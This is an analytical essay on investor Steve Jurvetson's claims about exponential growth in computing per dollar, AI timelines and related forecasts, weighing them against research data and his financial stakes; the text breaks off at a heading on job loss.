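# Steve Jurvetson's optimism about exponential technology and AI

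## Who is Steve Jurvetson, and why does he think computing progress compounds?

Steve Jurvetson, born in 1967, is an American venture capitalist who buys stakes in young companies and sits on their boards. He was an early backer of Tesla and SpaceX, and for more than twenty years he has argued in public that computing power gets cheaper at an exponential rate and that this will remake every industry. At Stanford he finished a degree in electrical engineering in two and a half years, took a master's and started a doctorate, as he told Tim Ferriss in *Steve Jurvetson (#317)*, a 2018 podcast. He worked at Hewlett-Packard, Apple, NeXT and the consultancy Bain, and after a Stanford MBA he made his name at the venture firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson (DFJ), an early investor in the email service Hotmail. He left DFJ in 2017 and founded Future Ventures the next year with Maryanna Saenko, a former DFJ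 colleague.

Several of Jurvetson's holdings gain if he is right about computing. He sat on Tesla's board from 2006 to 2020 and has been a SpaceX director since March 2009. Reuters reported in May 2026 that SpaceX expected him to serve on its audit committee. Future Ventures also invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). SpaceX now sells computing power as well as launches, and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported a contract with the AI developer Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month. Mythic, a far smaller company, makes analog chips for AI. Mythic (2025) described Jurvetson as its first investor and said he had recently rejoined its board.

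Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period. It appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis multiply the value by the same factor. Moore's law is Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on the most cost-effective chip doubles at a steady pace, which he put at every year in 1965 and every two years in 1975. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

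### The chart

Jurvetson found his central chart in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and has been adding newer machines to it ever since. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (steve.blog, 2009), he called it the most important chart in the technology business, and in later posts he called it the most important graph ever conceived. In *Moonshots @ Vision Weekend USA 2025*, a talk to the Foresight Institute in December 2025, he said he had shown it in every talk for over twenty years.

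The horizontal axis is time, starting in the 1890s. The vertical axis is the number of calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. It is logarithmic, and each tick is a hundredfold gain. Each dot is a machine that offered roughly the best value of its day, from a tabulator for the 1890 census through a wartime codebreaking machine to current AI chips.

In the 128-year version of the chart on his site, steve.blog, Jurvetson writes that he uses this quantity instead of transistors because customers buy speed and storage, and nobody outside a chip factory buys transistors. The measure also doesn't depend on any one technology, since a mechanical calculator has a price and a speed but no transistors. On this view, the trend Moore noticed in 1965 was a late part of a much older one, limited to one technology.

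Five kinds of machinery have led the chart in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Among integrated circuits, general-purpose processors (CPUs) led for thirty years, but in steve.blog's *Moore's Law over 120 Years*, a 2016 version of the chart, the seven newest dots were all Nvidia graphics chips (GPUs). A GPU does many small calculations side by side, which suits video games and also suits neural networks. The newest dots are now custom chips (ASICs) designed almost entirely for neural networks. Jurvetson treats Nvidia's H100, which has circuits for fast 8-bit arithmetic, as a transitional form between GPUs and ASICs.

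Jurvetson bases his central claim on these handoffs. Any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as it matures. But a general capability such as computation can keep growing exponentially, because a new technology takes over when the old one levels off. To him, evidence that silicon transistors are near their limits shows only that a handoff is due. This is a good answer to engineers who point to those limits, but it relies on the past record of handoffs and gives no reason why a successor must be ready in time.

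He also calls the trend "exogenous to the economy", meaning that its pace does not depend on economic conditions. He says the Depression, two world wars and various recessions bankrupted or enriched particular computer makers but did not change that pace. He made the same point in Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), during a deep recession. He thinks cheaper computing is instead the reason there is economic growth at all.

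### What the numbers imply

The 128-year version of the chart shows a 10²¹-fold gain, or about 70 doublings, one every 1.8 years on average. But in his December 2025 talk, Jurvetson gave the pace as "2x per year no matter what Intel tells you".

Both can be true if growth has sped up, and he thinks it has. In a 2023 post on steve.blog, he wrote that computing power per dollar had been doubling every year for the past 35 years. That accounts for 35 of the 70 doublings and leaves 35 for the first 93 years, or one every 2.7 years. The line therefore bends upwards on a logarithmic scale, and Jurvetson calls this growth double exponential.

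Jurvetson has sometimes claimed more than his own chart shows. In 2018 he told Ferriss that human capacity to compute had arguably been doubling roughly every year since the abacus. Doubling every year for 128 years would multiply capacity by about 3 × 10³⁸, some seventeen orders of magnitude more than the gain on his chart.

The choice between the average rate and the current one greatly affects a long-term forecast. Jurvetson advises businesses to plan on the trend continuing for another twenty years. Over that time, a doubling every 1.8 years produces a gain of about 2,000-fold, while a doubling every year produces a million-fold gain. Someone who planned a product around the faster rate would be short by a factor of 500 if progress followed the slower one.

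### Ideas that breed ideas

Jurvetson thinks progress should keep accelerating because all new technologies combine existing ones, an argument he makes most fully in the 2023 post. Each new idea can become part of later ones, so the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. He puts it at around 2ⁿ for *n* ideas and cites Reed's law, which the computer scientist David Reed proposed for the value of networks whose members can form groups. He thinks this process of combining ideas explains why several people often make the same discovery at nearly the same time (the ideas it needed had just become available), why cities are inventive, and why the internet should speed up progress.

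Jurvetson's wording shifts between pairs of ideas and groups of any size, whose numbers grow at very different rates. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. An eleventh idea raises the number of pairs to 55 and roughly doubles the number of groups to 2,036. Only the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of ideas, and most of those groups are useless.

How much the useless combinations matter depends on how rare good ones are. The economist Charles Jones worked this out in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023). If the usefulness of a random combination follows an exponential distribution, each further step up in quality is rarer by a constant factor, and the best of *N* random combinations improves only with the logarithm of *N*. Since *n* ingredients give 2ⁿ combinations, and the logarithm of 2ⁿ is proportional to *n*, the best available technology improves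 in step with the number of ingredients. It grows exponentially only if the number of ingredients does too. Recombination is therefore compatible with Jurvetson's curve but doesn't produce it alone.

The chip industry has kept Moore's law on course largely by hiring more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Alexey Guzey and co-authors objected to the paper's economy-wide results, arguing that total factor productivity, the part of output growth that labour and capital do not explain, is a poor measure of ideas. Their objection does not apply to the count of chip researchers.

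This makes it hard to call the trend "exogenous". A recession of two or three years may not slow it, since chip firms plan further ahead than that. But if each doubling takes more research than the last, the trend depends on the industry's revenue growing enough to pay for that research.

Jurvetson has a second mechanism, which I find stronger than the first.

Jurvetson also points to a more direct and more convincing feedback loop, in which engineers use today's computers to design better ones. If AI can do the research itself, the shortage of researchers eases. Jones takes that possibility seriously in slides for a Stanford reunion (2026), where he imagines billions of virtual research assistants inventing better chips, among other things. He also considers a scenario in which growth doesn't accelerate. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived over the past 150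 years, yet growth stayed near 2% a year. He suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing. In that case, Jurvetson would be half right, because cheap computing would contribute to growth without accelerating it.

### How far to trust the curve

The chart shows only record-setting machines, and Jurvetson acknowledges that it leaves out thousands of worse ones. Records can stand still but cannot fall, and with only a few machines from the decades before 1940, a pause of several years would be hard to see. So the chart is weak evidence that the Depression made no difference. There is evidence against him on the wars. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, with much faster improvement afterwards. The codebreaking machine Jurvetson cites was also a wartime government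 project.

The line's start and end points are also uncertain. A reader of the 2023 post asked why it had an analytical engine at about 1898, when Charles Babbage designed his in 1837 (and never finished it). The top-right dot is dated 2026, and Jurvetson marks it as a prediction about a Mythic chip, which had not yet been sold. The span from 1898 to 2026 is 128 years, so the 128 years may well run from the unfinished engine to the predicted chip.

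Jurvetson's figure for the total gain has also grown faster than the trend. It was 10¹⁹ over 125 years in the 2023 post, then 10²¹ over 128 years, and 10²² in the December 2025 talk. At one doubling a year, three extra years would multiply the total by eight, but the first increase was a hundredfold. These are round numbers, but much of the jump must come from which machines he chose as endpoints and how he counted their calculations.

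Calculations are hard to count consistently because they vary in size. Chips can work with numbers of 32 bits, 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and they process shorter numbers faster. In 2016 Jurvetson remarked that his son got between 11 and 44 trillion calculations per second from the same Nvidia card. Switching between 32-bit and 8-bit arithmetic would be expected to produce that fourfold spread, which equals two doublings on the chart. The saving to the user is real, since neural networks run well on short numbers, but an 8-bit AI chip is not doing the same work as a 1990s processor calculating with longer ones. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) avoids the problem by counting only 32-bit calculations, but this understates what modern chips do for AI.

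The research group Epoch AI instead multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. It also averages over the AI chips that customers bought rather than picking record holders. From 2023 to 2025, performance per inflation-adjusted dollar rose about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. The pace was about the same over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which is a little over five doublings in nine years.

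| Measure | Time to double | Gain over 20 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, 1975 version (transistors per chip) | 2 years | about 1,000-fold |
| Jurvetson's chart, average over 128 years | 1.8 years | about 2,000-fold |
| Epoch AI, chips bought 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | about 3,000-fold |
| Jurvetson's stated current pace | 1 year | about 1,000,000-fold |

Epoch AI's data series supports the trend but not the speed Jurvetson now claims for it. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That last period alone matches Jurvetson's rate. More expensive hardware also lowers the average. Google's TPU v6e, the best value in the data, offered about two and a half times the average performance per dollar at the end of 2025, although Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing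 partners, which makes it look like better value.

The same figures show that AI chips have improved 37-fold since 2016. This counts against the claim by the technology reporter John Markoff, in *The Next Wave* in the mid-2010s, that the exponential acceleration behind Silicon Valley's hopes had "clearly paused", though he had a point about CPUs.

Jurvetson could fairly add that hardware is only part of what a buyer of AI pays for. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell by a factor of five to ten each year for frontier models. That decline is far faster than in any series for chips, and it includes the effect of better software. Jurvetson has said that algorithms are improving faster than hardware. However, the benchmark price is a different quantity from the one on his chart, and the data cover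 a few years instead of a century.

### The next handoff

John Hennessy, a computer architect and former president of Stanford, gives the most direct reason to doubt that computing progress will keep compounding over the next twenty years. His January 2026 Stanford slides show that the time between generations of chip manufacturing is getting longer. Chipmakers gave up the industry's shared roadmap about ten years ago, after 25 years, because it had become too hard to follow.

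Jurvetson replies that the gains now come "largely lately through architectural advances", as he said in December 2025, meaning better arrangements of circuits for a particular job rather than smaller transistors. Hennessy agrees about the past decade. Google's AI chips went from 46 trillion operations per second in their second version to 2,300 trillion in their seventh, a fifty-fold rise. But Hennessy thinks the first decade of such specialised designs is nearly over and its easy gains "largely harvested". He doesn't predict a halt, but he thinks more progress will need new algorithms, models, architectures and manufacturing techniques together. The two disagree about whether another easy jump is available, and Jurvetson's candidate is analog computing of the kind Mythic does.

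A conventional chip wastes energy moving a neural network's stored numbers (its weights) from memory to the processor before each use. Hennessy's slides list 0.03 picojoules for an 8-bit addition and 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for a trip to memory outside the chip. Mythic instead stores each weight as electric charge in a flash-memory cell. Applying a voltage that represents the input produces a current proportional to the input times the weight, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. Since multiplying and adding are most of what a neural network does, the chip can do most of the work without moving the weights.

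The M1 is the chip that customers can get. Jurvetson told his audience that it started shipping in 2019, but Electronic Design's *Startup Rolls Out Analog Compute-in-Memory Chip for AI* (2020) dates the launch to December 2020, and EnterpriseAI's *Mythic AI Targets the Edge AI Market* still described the company as not shipping in June 2021. According to Mythic, the M1 does 25 trillion operations per second on three to four watts and holds up to 80 million weights. At 8 bits each, those weights take up 80 megabytes. Google's seventh-version chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, 2,400 times as much. The M1 may be enough for a small camera or drone, but a large language model needs far more memory, which a chart of calculations per dollar doesn't measure.

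Its successor, the chip behind the top-right dot, has not shipped. Jurvetson said in December 2025 that it would be available in 2026. In March 2026, Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* announced the memory cells for the next generation. That September, Mythic's home page, *Changing the world, not the planet*, still offered only the M1 for evaluation. Mythic's *Analog Era, Scaled Up* gives 2027 as the date for the new chip, Vanguard.

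A year's delay is ordinary for a chip start-up. The problem is that Jurvetson held a stake in Mythic when he put the forecast on a chart of price records. Then, in Mythic's December 2025 funding announcement, he praised its chips for beating all digital ones on "calculations/$", the quantity on his chart's vertical axis. He identifies the predicted dots on his site, and did so when a listener asked. But his forecast was based on a simple shrink of the old 40-nanometre design. Vanguard joins a 28-nanometre analog chip to a separate 5-nanometre digital one, so even when it goes on sale, it will not be the machine he plotted.

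## What does he predict, and how have his forecasts done?

Jurvetson's forecasts about AI have held up better than most of his others, though he rarely gave dates for them. In 2018 he told Ferriss that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was the biggest advance in engineering since the scientific method, and "the obvious path to AI in the broadest sense". He argued that a network learning to recognise pictures develops detectors for edges first, then symmetry, then eyes and faces, much as a baby's visual system does. Since networks had matched the brain's sensory layers, he expected them to match its emotional systems and frontal lobe next.

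This was far from certain at the time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that deep learning would have to be combined with quite different techniques to reach general intelligence. Deep networks have since advanced much further than that paper suggested, so Jurvetson deserves credit for the prediction. His analogy with the brain has held up less well, since the networks went from pictures to essays, code and mathematics without an obvious emotional stage in between.

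He was less careful about how far the change had already gone, telling Ferriss that computers, not people, now built most of Google's code. That was true only if a trained network counts as code. The claim later came true for code in the ordinary sense. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, though about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

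### When AI will match people

The 2029 date for AGI in Jurvetson's talks is Kurzweil's. Jurvetson told the Foresight Institute in December 2025 that Kurzweil still stood by it, and added that AGI was coming "in the next couple years". The shorter timeline may be Jurvetson's own interpretation, since 2029 was more than three years away.

His own estimate is shorter but covers less. In the October 2025 This Week in Startups episode *Legendary VC Steve Jurvetson looks ahead at neutral networks, Tesla, nuclear power*, the host asked him when AI would match the smartest person in every discipline. Jurvetson thought current kinds of system might beat a human at any question or task in "a year or two", and would be far ahead a year after that. He made an exception for agency, because a system that chooses and pursues its own goals would need some further step, and he didn't know what it would be.

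To explain the speed, he said that chips and algorithms had each been doubling in performance every year for about 15 years. Together, those rates quadruple effective computing each year. Even if intelligence rose in proportion to computing, which he gave no reason to believe, it would take five years to reach the "thousand times as smart" he mentioned in the same answer.

He also cited medicine, where he said AI alone beats both doctors and doctors using AI. There is good evidence for this in diagnosis from written cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to six such cases each. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone about 90%. But someone had already examined those patients and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's job.

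His July 2025 post *Grok 4 and the Exponential Approach to Human Intelligence* gives no date. In it, he celebrates the lead of xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find much easier than AI systems do, and repeats Musk's claim that the model was better than almost all PhDs in all fields. One model's lead over its rivals doesn't show exponential progress, and Jurvetson was an investor in xAI. But he was right that scores would climb quickly. Grok 4 had scored about 16%, and seven months later Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%.

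He sounded less sure in a July 2026 interview on the Silicon Valley Girl Podcast, which Long (龙) gives in Chinese in *SpaceX和Tesla早期投资人* (2026). Asked whether AI that learns and sets its own goals would arrive within three years, he said that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance at 30% for the following year, but that he himself did not know. He called his own "maybe" a convenient shortcut, not the product of serious thought. He pointed out that people still set the goals when AI helps to improve AI, and guessed that a new generation of reinforcement-learning laboratories, which train systems by trial and reward, might find what is missing.

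The podcast's question was about agency, so his answer doesn't contradict his "year or two" forecast from October 2025. That window runs from October 2026 to October 2027, and AI has not met the forecast yet. It has come remarkably far on questions with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presented a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, produced by OpenAI's models. The conjecture had been open since 1991.

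Whole jobs are harder for AI. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That is a large rise, but the best model still fails on more than half the projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them.

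It is too early to call the forecast a miss, though. The best agent's odds of success rose 27-fold, from about one success for every 39 failures to seven successes for every ten failures. Another rise of that size would take the score to about 95% by the end of 2027. Two measurements are too few to establish a trend, and the remaining projects may be the hardest. But Jurvetson's timeframe looks more plausible now than when he named it, at least for work that a client can specify in advance and receive as a file.

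### Computing, electricity and orbit

In the December 2025 talk, Jurvetson said that the computing used per AI model, and even the spending per model, had grown roughly tenfold a year for ten years. This is too high. Epoch AI estimates that computing for leading models grows four to five times a year. Over a decade, growth of 4.5 times a year multiplies computing by about 3.4 million, while tenfold growth multiplies it by ten billion, almost 3,000 times as much.

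The claim about spending is further off. If costs grew tenfold a year, the cost of training a model would rise from $1,000 to $10 trillion in a decade, about a third of annual US output. Cottier and colleagues, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), estimated that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which would be about 6,000-fold over a decade.

Growth of tenfold a year was once about right. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold a year. Jurvetson seems to have applied the rate of those early years to the whole decade.

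He told the same audience that electricity was now limiting the growth of data centres. He blamed transmission and local delivery more than generation, but he also said that gas turbines were sold out for the next eight years. He put data centres' share of US electricity at over 10%, which was probably too high. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated 4.4% for 2023 and projected 6.7% to 12% for 2028. By July 2026, Long reports, he ranked energy third among AI's bottlenecks, behind talent and computing power. Future Ventures has invested in both nuclear fusion and fission, so he stands to gain if the shortage lasts.

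One way to avoid relying on the grid is to build data centres where power is generated. Jurvetson argued that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is now fast enough to deliver a model's answers from anywhere, so an operator could build beside a remote reactor or a deep geothermal well. He was also intrigued by a company, not one of his investments, that wants to float data centres in the southern oceans and run them on wave power.

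Data centres in orbit are the extreme case. Jurvetson was sceptical of them until a few months before the talk, then changed his mind after using xAI's Grok to work out how large a radiator one would need. In a vacuum, a computer can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat black panel at 27°C radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each face, so a panel using both faces would need an area of roughly 1,100 square metres to shed a megawatt. Solar panels at 25% efficiency would need about 2,900 square metres to supply that megawatt. The radiator would be smaller than the solar array even with a generous margin for heat from the Sun and the Earth, so his change of mind was sound on this point.

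The economics are much less certain. Solar panels in a suitable orbit are always in sunlight and need no batteries. He put the cost advantage at fivefold or more but didn't show how he got that figure. Whether orbit is cheaper depends on launch prices and on how long chips last where nobody can replace them. He repeated Musk's talk of launching 300 gigawatts of computing a year, equal to about 60% of average US electricity use. For comparison, the start-up Starcloud sent a single Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025. Jurvetson sits on the board of SpaceX, which would launch much of this hardware.

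Someone in the audience asked whether the trillions going into data centres might be wasted if cars and other devices did the computing instead. Jurvetson didn't think so, because "there's no upper bound on how much compute we want". He worried more that training hardware would go out of date quickly. People may want more computing without paying enough to cover the cost of a data centre, and he seems to know this. He said that his firm, Future Ventures, was not investing in data-centre construction and that he didn't understand the business model "at all". But the firm did own part of xAI, whose giant cluster in Memphis he had just praised.

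### From cheap computing to cheap everything

Jurvetson thinks every business eventually becomes an information business, where the company that processes information best beats its competitors. In his view, a farmer wins through better seed genetics rather than harder work, and a carmaker wins through its self-driving software. He expects AI chips costing less than a dollar to spread into cameras, sensors and household appliances, where voice control could cost less than the plastic buttons it replaces. He also told Ferriss that people would stop paying for medical diagnosis. Free chatbots have made that partly true, though a patient still needs someone to do the blood test.

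SpaceX and Tesla are his main evidence. Both brought software engineers' habits, especially fast cycles of testing and revision, into industries that had changed little in decades. They are impressive cases, but he chose them as evidence after they had succeeded. By his own account, perhaps hundreds of electric-car, battery and solar start-ups failed before Tesla or around the same time.

In July 2026, according to Long, he named energy, agriculture and construction as the industries that AI would hit within three years. He reasoned that they are huge, take a growing share of the economy and use less digital technology than any others. This fits agriculture badly, since farming is only about 4% of world output. He said he had tried investing in construction several times and failed, and was still looking.

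The forecast also seems inconsistent with what he said later in the same interview. He said that physical things take time to change, because people keep a car for 11 or 12 years and even a billion robots would take a long while to build, whereas call centres could switch to AI almost overnight. By that reasoning, his three industries should be among the last to change. He could be right about AI in seed design or building plans by 2029, but power stations, farms and houses will take longer to replace.

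His forecast about driving faces the same delay. Jurvetson (2026), in *The difficulty with trying to understand how AI works*, said that within 20 years no human would have reason to drive anything. For that to happen, nearly every new vehicle would have to be driverless by the early 2030s, because cars last for many years.

His boldest economic claim is that all physical goods will eventually cost about a dollar a pound. He told Ferriss that manufacturing methods are converging, and that factories will increasingly grow materials with algae and other organisms or build them from carbon, which is plentiful. Materials would then be cheap whatever their shape, and buyers would pay extra only for design and other intellectual property. A 4,000-pound car would cost $4,000 before its design and software, compared with around $50,000 for the average new car in the United States.

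The claim has two difficulties. First, some elements are scarce or expensive to refine. Copper costs several dollars a pound, and Jurvetson's firm is investing in copper refining and deep-sea mining because it expects such materials to be in short supply. Second, a low production cost doesn't guarantee a low price. He accepts this for medicines, where a pill may cost almost nothing to make but patents keep it expensive. So the claim is best read as an undated forecast about the cost of manufacturing.

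Jurvetson has worked out the mechanism most fully for cultured meat. A producer takes stem cells from an animal, multiplies them in a vat and puts them on an edible scaffold, where they fuse into muscle fibres. He had tasted the duck made by Memphis Meats, one of his investments, and found it the same as ordinary duck. He told Ferriss that cost was the only remaining problem, and that producers could cut it with bigger vats, cheaper feed for the cells and better engineering of the cells. He thought the first two would be almost effortless gains.

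Bigger vats have turned out to have serious drawbacks. The chemical engineer David Humbird modelled large plants in *Scale-up economics for cultured meat* (2021) and put the cost of the cells at $37 a kilogram, or about $17 a pound, in the cheaper of two designs. That excludes the cost of turning the cells into a product such as steak. Cells in a large vat poison themselves with their waste, and keeping bacteria out is expensive. Memphis Meats, now called Upside Foods, won US approval to sell cultured chicken in June 2023, but the product has remained niche, and Florida banned its sale in 2024. Jurvetson still thinks that people will not slaughter animals for meat 500 years from now. When he listed alternative proteins in July 2026, he described mycelium, the thread-like body of a fungus, as the fastest growing.

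### The forecasts with dates

| Forecast | Due | Could the technology do it? | Did people adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilotless airliners (early 2000s, as he recalled in 2018) | 2020 | Largely, in test flights | No |
| Quantum computers that outperform any other computer (2018) | About 2020 | On one artificial task, with the margin in dispute | Not for practical work |
| From 2 to 6 billion people online, thanks to satellites (2018) | 2023 | Yes, satellite broadband was on sale | 5.4 billion online, few of them by satellite |
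| Cultured meat affects many people's lives (2018) | 2028–2038 | Yes, at a high cost | Barely, so far |
| AI beats people at any task they set it (2025) | October 2026 to October 2027 | Not yet | Not yet due |
| AI hits energy, agriculture and construction (2026) | July 2029 | Too early to say | Too early to say |

Jurvetson made his forecast of pilotless flight in a brainstorming session on airport security, some time between 2002 and 2005. Asked to look 18 years ahead, he assumed 18 doublings of computing power, a gain of about 260,000-fold, and concluded that planes could fly themselves by 2020. Without a cockpit, nobody could hijack a plane and use it as a weapon, so airports could drop most of their security checks. In 2020, Airbus got a test A350 to taxi, take off and land by itself using cameras, but airlines kept their pilots.

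Jurvetson told Ferriss that airliners could already land better than a pilot, and that people on the ground could steer them to the gate by remote control. Pilotless flight therefore hardly needed further doublings in computing power. The obstacles were safety regulators, pilots' unions and passengers, and the falling cost of computing has no bearing on any of them.

His quantum forecast rested on a rule he named Rose's law, after Geordie Rose, a founder of the quantum computer maker D-Wave. Rose had one working qubit, the quantum version of a bit, in 2002 and predicted that the number would double every year. Jurvetson, who had sat on D-Wave's board for over 15 years, told Ferriss in 2018 that the prediction had held for 16 years. He was wrong, because sixteen doublings would have produced 65,536 qubits, and D-Wave's largest machine at the time had about 2,000, or about eleven doublings.

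From that curve he expected quantum computers to beat any computer on Earth within a couple of years. Google announced in October 2019 that its Sycamore chip had taken 200 seconds to do a calculation that would take the best supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM replied that a supercomputer could do it in two and a half days. The task, sampling the output of a random quantum circuit, had no practical use. Jurvetson's timing was good if his forecast is read narrowly, but Google's machine had a different design from D-Wave's.

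He had invested in the hope that exact simulation of molecules would help design drugs. The big advance in that area came instead from neural networks, the other technology he was promoting. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a neural network that runs on ordinary digital chips, predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

In 2018 he predicted that satellites would take the number of people online from 2 billion to 6 billion within five years. His starting figure was too low. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, counted 3.9 billion that year and 5.4 billion in 2023. Starlink had launched by then and worked well, but it had only a little over 2 million subscribers. Most of the 1.5 billion newcomers used mobile networks on the ground. The number of people online reached 6 billion in 2025, two years later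 than he predicted and mostly without satellites.

Jurvetson has an explanation for such misses. On This Week in Startups, the host played a 2015 clip in which Jurvetson asked Musk about the world ten years ahead. Musk predicted that AI would be beyond anything the public appreciated, that most new cars would be electric and that most energy would be sustainable. He was right about AI, but only about a quarter of new cars in 2025 were electric, even counting plug-in hybrids. Jurvetson answered that old equipment lasts for years and politics gets in the way, so it is better to ask which changes are inevitable than when they will happen. That is reasonable advice for an investor who never sells his shares, but a start-up can run out of money while it waits, and a forecast without a date is almost impossible to get wrong.

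This happened to Rethink Robotics, one of his investments, which made a two-armed factory robot that workers could train by moving its arms. The robot used cheap springs and motors, and its arms shook. The company realised too late that it had to design its own motors, and US rules on foreign investment blocked a sale to a Chinese buyer. Rethink went out of business before developers of humanoid robots reached the same conclusion about motors.

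## What does he think could go wrong?

In 2018 Jurvetson told Ferriss that his three biggest worries were inequality and the unrest it could cause, bioterrorism, and climate change. He did not list AI separately, but he expected technology like it to widen inequality. He also mentioned asteroids, but thought a satellite costing less than $400 million could find the dangerous ones decades ahead, early enough for a slight nudge to make them miss Earth.

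Jurvetson had an unusual fear about the climate: that melting ice could stop the ocean currents. He said this had happened during a past mass extinction, when bacteria that give off hydrogen sulphide gas took over the seas. A former director of NASA's Ames Research Center had told him that the gas can put rats into hibernation for two days at a time, which Jurvetson explained as a survival trick from that extinction. His fear is a poor guide to the coming decades. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had medium confidence that the main Atlantic circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, and heat, drought and floods are already doing harm.

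### A few winners at every level

Jurvetson expected inequality to grow. He argued that every business becomes an information business, and that information businesses tend to have very few winners, citing Google and Facebook. A few people inside those firms collect most of the wealth. He expected this pattern to spread as software moves into farming, cars and aerospace. He looked for something that would slow the concentration of wealth, but mostly found things that would speed it up. For instance, people who can't keep up may turn against science, and he thought entire countries were doing so and would fall further behind.

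US pay records partly support Jurvetson. In *Firming Up Inequality* (2019), Song, Price and colleagues found that two-thirds of the rise in US earnings inequality from 1978 to 2013 was between firms and one-third within them. But the gap between firms grew because high earners increasingly worked alongside other high earners. His account, that a firm wins its market and its people get rich, explains less of the gap than he implied.

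AI is a harder case for him than search or social media. The cost of training a leading model keeps rising, which favours a handful of rich companies, and even Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. Yet the lead changes quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, Google's model soon overtook Grok 4. A business can also switch models much more easily than a Facebook user can move all their friends to another network, and the price of a given level of performance falls several-fold each year. So far, the market seems to have a few strong firms, none with a permanent lead.

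Kevin Kelly, who writes the blog The Technium, thinks AI is probably more centralised now than it will ever be again, because the most reliable way to make it smarter at present is to make it bigger. Jurvetson has become less certain. In April 2026 he asked whether the opportunities would go to a few companies or to a wide range of start-ups, and left the question open.

The only brake he could see in 2018 was philanthropy. He had known many founders before and after they made their billions, and he thought that people who get that rich in under five years can't honestly credit hard work and superior intelligence, so they give the money back. He admired Bill Gates's campaigns against polio and malaria, which he said governments could not take on in the same way because such campaigns outlast any politician.

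This is the weakest part of the argument. Governments working through the World Health Organization eradicated smallpox by 1980, and they pay for much of the polio campaign. All charitable giving in the United States, including small gifts, comes to about 2% of GDP, while taxes come to about a quarter. If a billionaire's fortune grows 8% a year and its owner gives away 3% of it each year, it still doubles in about 15 years. In his search for a brake, Jurvetson missed taxation and competition law, the two that governments already use.

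### Free basics

As remedies, he proposed in 2018 experimenting with a universal basic income and providing food, shelter, clothing and healthcare for free. He pointed out that American companies with more than 1,000 employees often run their own health plans because it is cheaper than paying an insurer. If all physical goods cost about a dollar a pound, he thought, employers could provide the other basics too, much as some already provide lunch. He also suggested a scheme like the Peace Corps, in which some years of service would earn a longer period of healthcare. For the world's poorest billion people, he suggested starting with cheap generic medicines. He thought people who no longer feared for their children's health could turn to poetry, science or whatever else they found meaningful.

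Employers are a strange choice to provide this help, since the people who need it most would be those without an employer. The dollar-a-pound rule also fits shelter badly, because land makes up much of the price of a home in an expensive city, and cheaper materials don't lower the price of land.

The basic-income experiments got their funding. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. Those on the larger payment worked a little over an hour less per week and spent most of that time on leisure. Education and training didn't rise overall, though younger people may have studied more. These results fall short of the renaissance Jurvetson had in mind. But people who know the money will stop after three years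 have good reason to keep working, so the trial couldn't show how they would live if the payments were permanent and jobs were scarce.

### Job loss

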